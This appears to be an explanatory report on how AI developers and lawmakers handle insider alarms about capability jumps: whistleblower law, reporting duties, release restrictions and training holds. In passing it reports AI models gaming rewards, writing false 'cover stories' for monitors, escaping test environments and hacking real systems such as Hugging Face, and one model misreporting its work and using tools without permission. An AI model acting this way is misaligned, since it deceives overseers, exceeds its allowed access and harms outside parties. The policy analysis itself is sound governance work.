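Two years later, Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives." Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Earlier researchers had resigned with similar warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that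 this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed.

Coxon's resignation had a quick effect in Washington. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people close to the talks, it had largely motivated a bipartisan safety bill that three senators were negotiating. But Coxon's posts were about the direction of the whole industry and gave outsiders no particular model or measurement to check. By resigning, he also gave up the access he would need to notice the next capability jump.

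### What staff told Axios

Mills reported in Axios in November 2026 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models for internal use only.

The sources said that models trained by trial and error get better at gaming their rewards, and that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit first.

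OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," that the company might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed pretraining for one model to improve security. Anthropic's point about internal use is a good argument against keeping the best models inside. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed that many of its staff held these views.

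The report is strong evidence that the disagreement exists but weak evidence of how widespread it is. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Some of the sources were also from outside the companies. Either company could measure how many staff share the concern by adding a question about safe release to the kind of random staff survey described earlier.

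### Routes inside the company

The oldest way to raise a concern is to tell a manager, and then that manager's manager. OpenAI publishes its Raising Concerns Policy, which includes an anonymous hotline, and Anthropic promises staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its safety policy. A capability jump isn't a breach, so someone who has only seen a startling result may reasonably wonder whether these channels are meant for them.

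The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets a minimum by requiring large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious AI incidents. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the state's AI transparency law. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

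This would have prevented a dispute like the one in 2023 about whether the board knew. It also deals with the futility problem, since the person who raised the alarm hears what happened to it. But quarterly reporting suits misconduct better than a sudden jump. If someone raises an alarm just after a report goes out, the directors may not hear about it for three months, and staff may have been using the model for most of that time. A developer that takes jumps seriously needs a faster path to at least one director, such as the 72-hour step in the earlier timetable.

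Anonymity may also offer little protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a company can probably guess who filed a report if only a small group can use the channel, and that the law doesn't explicitly forbid it from trying. Only a handful of people may have seen a new checkpoint's scores, which would make guessing easier. LawAI adds that an in-house legal team, whose duty would be to the company, might run the channel.

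### What companies must report, and when

SB 53 defines four kinds of *critical safety incident*. Three require actual harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights that causes injury or death, harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and loss of control of a model that results in people being hurt. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

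A capability jump is none of these. Officials are more likely to hear of one through another duty, which requires large developers to send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They are confidential, and a company that hasn't assessed the new model has nothing to summarise.

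The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A capability jump from better methods could happen in a model below that threshold. In January 2026, LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as developers publicly known to have crossed it.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is also mainly about incidents. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting a computing-power threshold, or of learning that it will. That can give officials notice before a model is finished, but the notice covers only the computing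 power used, and an unexpected jump in the model's capabilities doesn't trigger a second one.

### Does the law protect a warning about capability alone?

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco sees a checkpoint score far above its forecast, and the engineer's manager decides to carry on. Nobody has been hurt, and the company has broken no rule. If the engineer is fired for telling a state or federal official only that the model is much better than expected, SB 53 almost certainly offers no protection.

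The engineer has a better case for legal protection after working out what the model might do. SB 53 protects a report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company if the engineer has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. The report can be protected even if no one has been harmed and no law has been broken. But the risk has to be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model also has to cause that harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

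"This model can now find and exploit unknown flaws on its own, and we are about to give it internet access" might well qualify. Faster AI research isn't on the list, so "This model will double the pace of our research" probably wouldn't qualify unless the engineer could connect it to something that is. This is a large gap, because Anthropic and OpenAI both treat the ability to speed up AI research as one of their most serious thresholds.

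The engineer's job also has to be one the law covers. LawAI thinks most people whose work relates to safety are probably covered, but the wording is vague and a court may have to settle it. An evaluator appears to be covered, but someone on the pretraining team who notices the loss curve dropping may not be, even though that person could be the first to know. The law does not cover contractors or outside evaluators such as those Anthropic plans to embed.

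All employees have some protection if the company has broken the law, which includes failing to follow its own published safety framework or making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. So if the framework requires a new assessment after a large gain in capability and managers skip it, any employee can report that. This gives staff a practical reason to want precise frameworks, because it is much easier to show that a company missed a 30-day deadline than that it misjudged whether progress was "substantially accelerating."

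Critics think the protection is far too narrow. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* argues that employers could have legally fired or sued many well-known insiders who spoke out, even with the law in place, and reports that several early supporters regretted the limits in the final version. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency, so it offers little to people who talk to reporters or post on X.

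Proving retaliation is difficult too. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 helps in the cases it covers. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with revenue above $500 million, but the employee can also sue.

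New York law gives more protection to someone whose concern is purely about safety. The state's general labour law, which predates the RAISE Act, protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. EU law protects people who report breaches, including breaches of the AI Act, and in some circumstances protects them if they go public. It wouldn't obviously help someone reporting a lawful but alarming result, or an engineer employed in California.

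No general federal law covers such warnings from private-sector staff. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and contractors, and stop companies from using contracts to waive those protections. It was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues thought its best chance of passing was a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill. They describe it as protecting people who disclose a substantial and specific danger, but its wording is slightly narrower, because it covers a *failure to respond appropriately* to such a danger. An engineer who called an official on the day of the surprising result, before managers had decided anything, might not yet have a failure to report. The bill would also protect warnings about security weak enough to let someone steal an advanced model, which could matter a great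 deal just after a jump.

| | Whom it protects | Would a warning about capability alone count? |
|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | Only with a credible route to a catastrophe of a listed kind |
| **California, general law** | All employees | No, unless the company has broken a law, such as by ignoring its framework |
| **New York, general law** | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Yes, if it points to a substantial and specific danger |
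| **EU rules** | People with a work connection to the company | No, unless there is a breach of EU law |
| **Federal bill, if passed** | Current and former employees and contractors | Only if the company has failed to respond properly to a danger |

In practice, an engineer is safer writing down the danger as well as the score: what the model could do, to whom, by what route, and which part of the company's framework applies. This also makes the alarm better, because a manager can check each part. But it takes time, and one person has to work out the consequences of a result that perhaps no one at the company understands yet.

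The alternative is to put the duty to report on the company. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill from June that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities even if no incident has occurred. Officials would then depend less on employees willing to risk their jobs to raise a concern about a metric, though they would still depend on managers agreeing that the capability was dangerous.

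## What have AI developers done after an alarm, and what did it cost?

Since 2019, AI developers have sometimes acted on warnings by releasing models to fewer people, telling the government before the public, cancelling a release or delaying training. Not all of these actions followed a capability jump, and the companies have published very little about what the decisions cost.

### Releasing a model to fewer people

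In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fluent text. OpenAI published only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

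Critics called this a false alarm, and some called it a publicity stunt. They were right that the danger was overstated, at least for a model of that size. OpenAI misjudged what people would do with GPT-2, but it was right that a capability had jumped, because GPT-2 wrote far better than earlier models. The staged release probably doesn't explain the lack of misuse, since two computer scientists had published their own copy of the full-sized model by August. GPT-2 wasn't a product, so the delay cost OpenAI almost no revenue. OpenAI did lose some credibility, because critics brought up GPT-2 for years afterwards when a company called a model dangerous.

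Anthropic had much better evidence when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave the model only to a limited group of organisations for defensive security work, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's safety policy didn't require this. Its staff had already been using a first version widely for six weeks, so the restriction reduced the risk of misuse by outsiders but not the risks of internal use.

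Later events support the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal. This makes the comparison with GPT-2 look weak, though it doesn't prove that attackers would have done serious harm with Mythos Preview. Much of the downside of the decision fell on security teams outside the chosen group, who couldn't use the model to find flaws in their own software. There seems to be no published estimate of how large that downside was.

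### Telling the government first

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are not publishing their methods. They had planned to move their own systems to newer, unaffected standards in several years' time, but brought this forward to the first half of 2027.

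The companies say they told the government "promptly," but they are withholding the exact discovery timelines too, so outsiders can't tell whether that meant a day or a month. The companies could perhaps have published the number of days between discovery and report, since it would probably help an attacker much less than a method would.

The news started to leak before anyone announced it. On 30 November, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough against encryption. Experts had dismissed some of the rumours as overblown or mistaken. The companies confirmed the central point five days later, though some of the rumoured details may still have been wrong.

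The official warnings then caused confusion of their own. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal agencies announced on 2 December that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. One of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in a separate notice that day. Both statements can be true, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but Reuters couldn't reconcile them at first. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says the conflicting warnings rattled markets.

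The alarm looks justified. Two companies raised it separately, and Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid. Because the dates and methods are still secret, it is harder to judge whether the companies handled the alarm well. Officials and the companies had to decide case by case what to tell the public, which may partly explain why their messages didn't match.

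### A permanent place to report dangerous capabilities

In 2024 Joe O'Brien and colleagues proposed a standing channel for reporting dangerous capabilities, modeled on how security researchers report software flaws. Whoever finds such a capability would report it to a government coordinator, who would pass the report to the defenders best placed to reduce the danger. The channel would fill a gap in laws such as California's, which don't count a capability jump as an incident if it has hurt nobody.

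*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) builds on that idea with a two-layer proposal modelled on the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In the reporting layer, company evaluators, outside testers and independent researchers would send a standard report to a government clearinghouse. Its staff would sort reports by severity and send each to a working group for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage of models. The groups would have response plans ready and could take extreme cases to the National Security Council.

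The other layer sets safeguards according to how much damage a model could do. It estimates this as

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

where C is the effective computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1. A highly autonomous model in a sealed test environment might have an A of 0.9 and an R of 0.01, for a score of 0.009 × C. If it breaks out and R rises to 0.5, the score becomes 0.45 × C, fifty times as high.

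Mehta would set a minimum value for R so that a sealed model never counts as harmless, and would have the coordinator update the score whenever a model's reach changes. But a developer learns of an escape only after it happens. The score is therefore likely to be too low for a model whose abilities its developer has underestimated, which is what an alarm about a capability jump is meant to catch. Mehta's proposal partly covers this by tightening controls as soon as a test result exceeds a pre-declared threshold.

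The proposal also discounts testing done with little access. An hour with full access to a model's internals counts as one hour, while an hour through the ordinary public interface counts as 0.2. Mehta calls these weights placeholders. Nobody has yet tried the system, which would start as a voluntary pilot. Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security receive reports and the government's AI testing centre evaluate them, but neither can require a company to report anything.

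A channel like this would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a known recipient for their findings, and might have produced one public message instead of two. It wouldn't have settled who else should know. The Rupture Brief raises the concern that knowledge of where cryptography fails is becoming "the private holding" of two companies and the officials they consult. A clearinghouse would add to that concentration, and its files would be very valuable to a spy.

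### Cancelling a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch by October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

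So OpenAI cancelled the model because it failed alignment tests, not because of a capability jump. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but OpenAI didn't give that as the reason. An alarm based on a capability index would have missed the problem. Capability still matters, because a model that can work alone for longer can overstep its instructions many times before anyone checks.

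OpenAI says it was right to withhold the model, but outsiders can't test that because the company never released it. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes wording that suggests a close call, which makes the decision a useful counterexample to the idea that companies always give in to commercial pressure in the last weeks before a launch. OpenAI also had other products to fall back on. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The company lost only the extra revenue a better model would have brought in, and it hasn't published an estimate of that amount.

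### Slowing development

OpenAI's August alarm was about a capability, the original Astra's hacking ability, and it turned out to be correct. Boaz Barak, one of OpenAI's safety researchers, wrote that he was "[p]roud that we are erring on the side of caution," as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). On 1 September, 25 days after making the alarm public, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so. In tests led by experts, it had found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

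OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and released the model that month with stronger safeguards. If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening security, staff would have worked with a Critical model under the old rules for almost four weeks.

That summer OpenAI also had a clear miss. During a cybersecurity test, an unreleased model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki explained that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, put its largest training run on hold and begun to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. For its most capable training runs, it also made compulsory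 a new monitoring system that checks every token and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. These steps responded to both the breach and the Astra alarm, so OpenAI's published costs can't be attributed to either one alone.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a paragraph by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The main aims were to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Amodei says that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. Anthropic could extend it if progress by January is too slow.

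Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that block misuse. It also held back one model from full internal use while it strengthened monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Such a wait suits a capability alarm because it gives evaluators time to discover what a model can do before it contributes to its successor.

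Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during the six weeks, so the company can start the next model late but with better methods. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model.

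| Waiting period, if kept up throughout | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians come from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, and they don't measure whether Anthropic used the six weeks well. The delay could be worth far more than three days if Anthropic uses it to make its next model much harder to steal, but almost nothing if security is no better in January. Since no alarm went off, there is no hit or false alarm to score. The fair test is whether Anthropic meets the standard it says it was missing in November.

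### What does a false alarm cost?

No developer has published the cost of a needless hold, which the formula for setting a trigger requires. The cases above give figures for some parts of that cost.

The best numbers are for *computing time*. OpenAI's two-week pause is 336 hours, about ten times the 34 hours a year that the developer in the earlier timetable would lose to false alarms. The monitoring probably uses up more computing time than the pause, because it adds roughly 20% to the computing a run needs. With the same machines, a 30-day run takes 36 days. Over a year, that is equivalent to losing about two months of training on the affected models. A developer worried about the computing time lost to holds should therefore also look at the safeguards it leaves on afterwards. During a hold, staff can still use the computers for tests or for serving customers.

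Estimates of the time lost to a hold vary widely, and they measure different things. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay to its next model uses up nearly half of that lead. Lifland's estimate of two to three days is for the delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. A hold on one training run can therefore use up a large part of a company's commercial lead while barely slowing progress towards danger, so it is hardly worthwhile unless staff use the time to fix something.

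Neither company has put a figure on lost revenue. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement, so investors evidently didn't expect the six-week delay to do much damage. But one opening price is weak evidence, especially since Amodei announced other things in the same essay, including moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. That transfer also leaves fewer people building models, and it could easily last longer than the delay.

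*Delayed benefits* are the hardest to estimate, and there seem to be no published figures. Customers wait longer for a better model, as do researchers who might have used it to find a treatment or fix a bug. If a false alarm delays a release by a month, users lose a month of the new model's advantage over the best one already available. That advantage is small when companies release models every few weeks, but a real jump in capability would by definition make the new model much better, so users lose the most from a delay when the alarm is true.

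The damage to credibility depends on who hears about the alarm. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 hurt its reputation because the warning was public. If an alarm leads to a six-hour hold and turns out to be a scoring error, the developer can keep the incident internal.

### What does a miss cost?

The Hugging Face breach is the best available example, though no published figure covers the damage. It shows that a company that misses an alarm seldom avoids a hold. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had to deal with the break-in and the investigation as well as the pause. If a miss usually leads to a hold about as long as a false alarm would, it must be at least as harmful as a false alarm, and the trigger should never be above 50%. Nobody has the data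 to say how far below 50% it should be.

The company also bears only part of the harm from a miss. A needless hold uses up the developer's own time and money, whereas a stolen or escaped model mostly harms other people. Suppose a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless hold in total, but only a tenth of the harm falls on the company. A manager who counts only the company's losses will use a ratio of 5 and set the trigger at about 17%, while counting everyone's losses would put it at about 2%. That manager would carry on with a checkpoint that has a 10% chance of being a dangerous jump, even after doing the sums correctly. This is a good argument for having someone outside the company help set the ratio, even if its staff estimate the probabilities.

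### Are the warnings marketing?

A company that warns about its own model also tells customers and investors how powerful the model is. Critics raised this objection about GPT-2. They raised a related one in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of leading developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics accused them of virtue signalling and of seeking regulation that would suit their own companies. They also complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) says all of this criticism has merit.

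The rise in Anthropic's share price fits the charge, since a company whose value goes up when it announces a delay doesn't appear to be losing money by being cautious. Amodei (2026) replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead "at many points." In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) only partly accepts this. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company in the short term, and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

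Some warnings are hard to explain as marketing. OpenAI told its customers that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less honest and more likely to exceed its instructions, which is unlikely to help sell the next version. The employees who spoke to Mills did so anonymously, and several criticised their own executives.

A warning can be good publicity and still be true. The Astra announcement in August drew attention to a product that OpenAI was about to sell, and further tests confirmed the warning within a month. Anyone judging a public warning can ask what the company gave up and whether someone outside has checked the evidence. Outside checks are becoming easier at Anthropic, where evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have what Johnson calls "employee-like access."

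The objection applies to announcements, and most internal alarms are never announced. A developer could keep alarms separate from announcements by first reporting a suspected jump to its embedded evaluators and a government contact, and telling its communications staff only after the checks are finished. The public would hear later, but a false alarm would damage the developer's credibility much less, and staff would have one less reason to wonder whether a colleague's warning was meant for the press.
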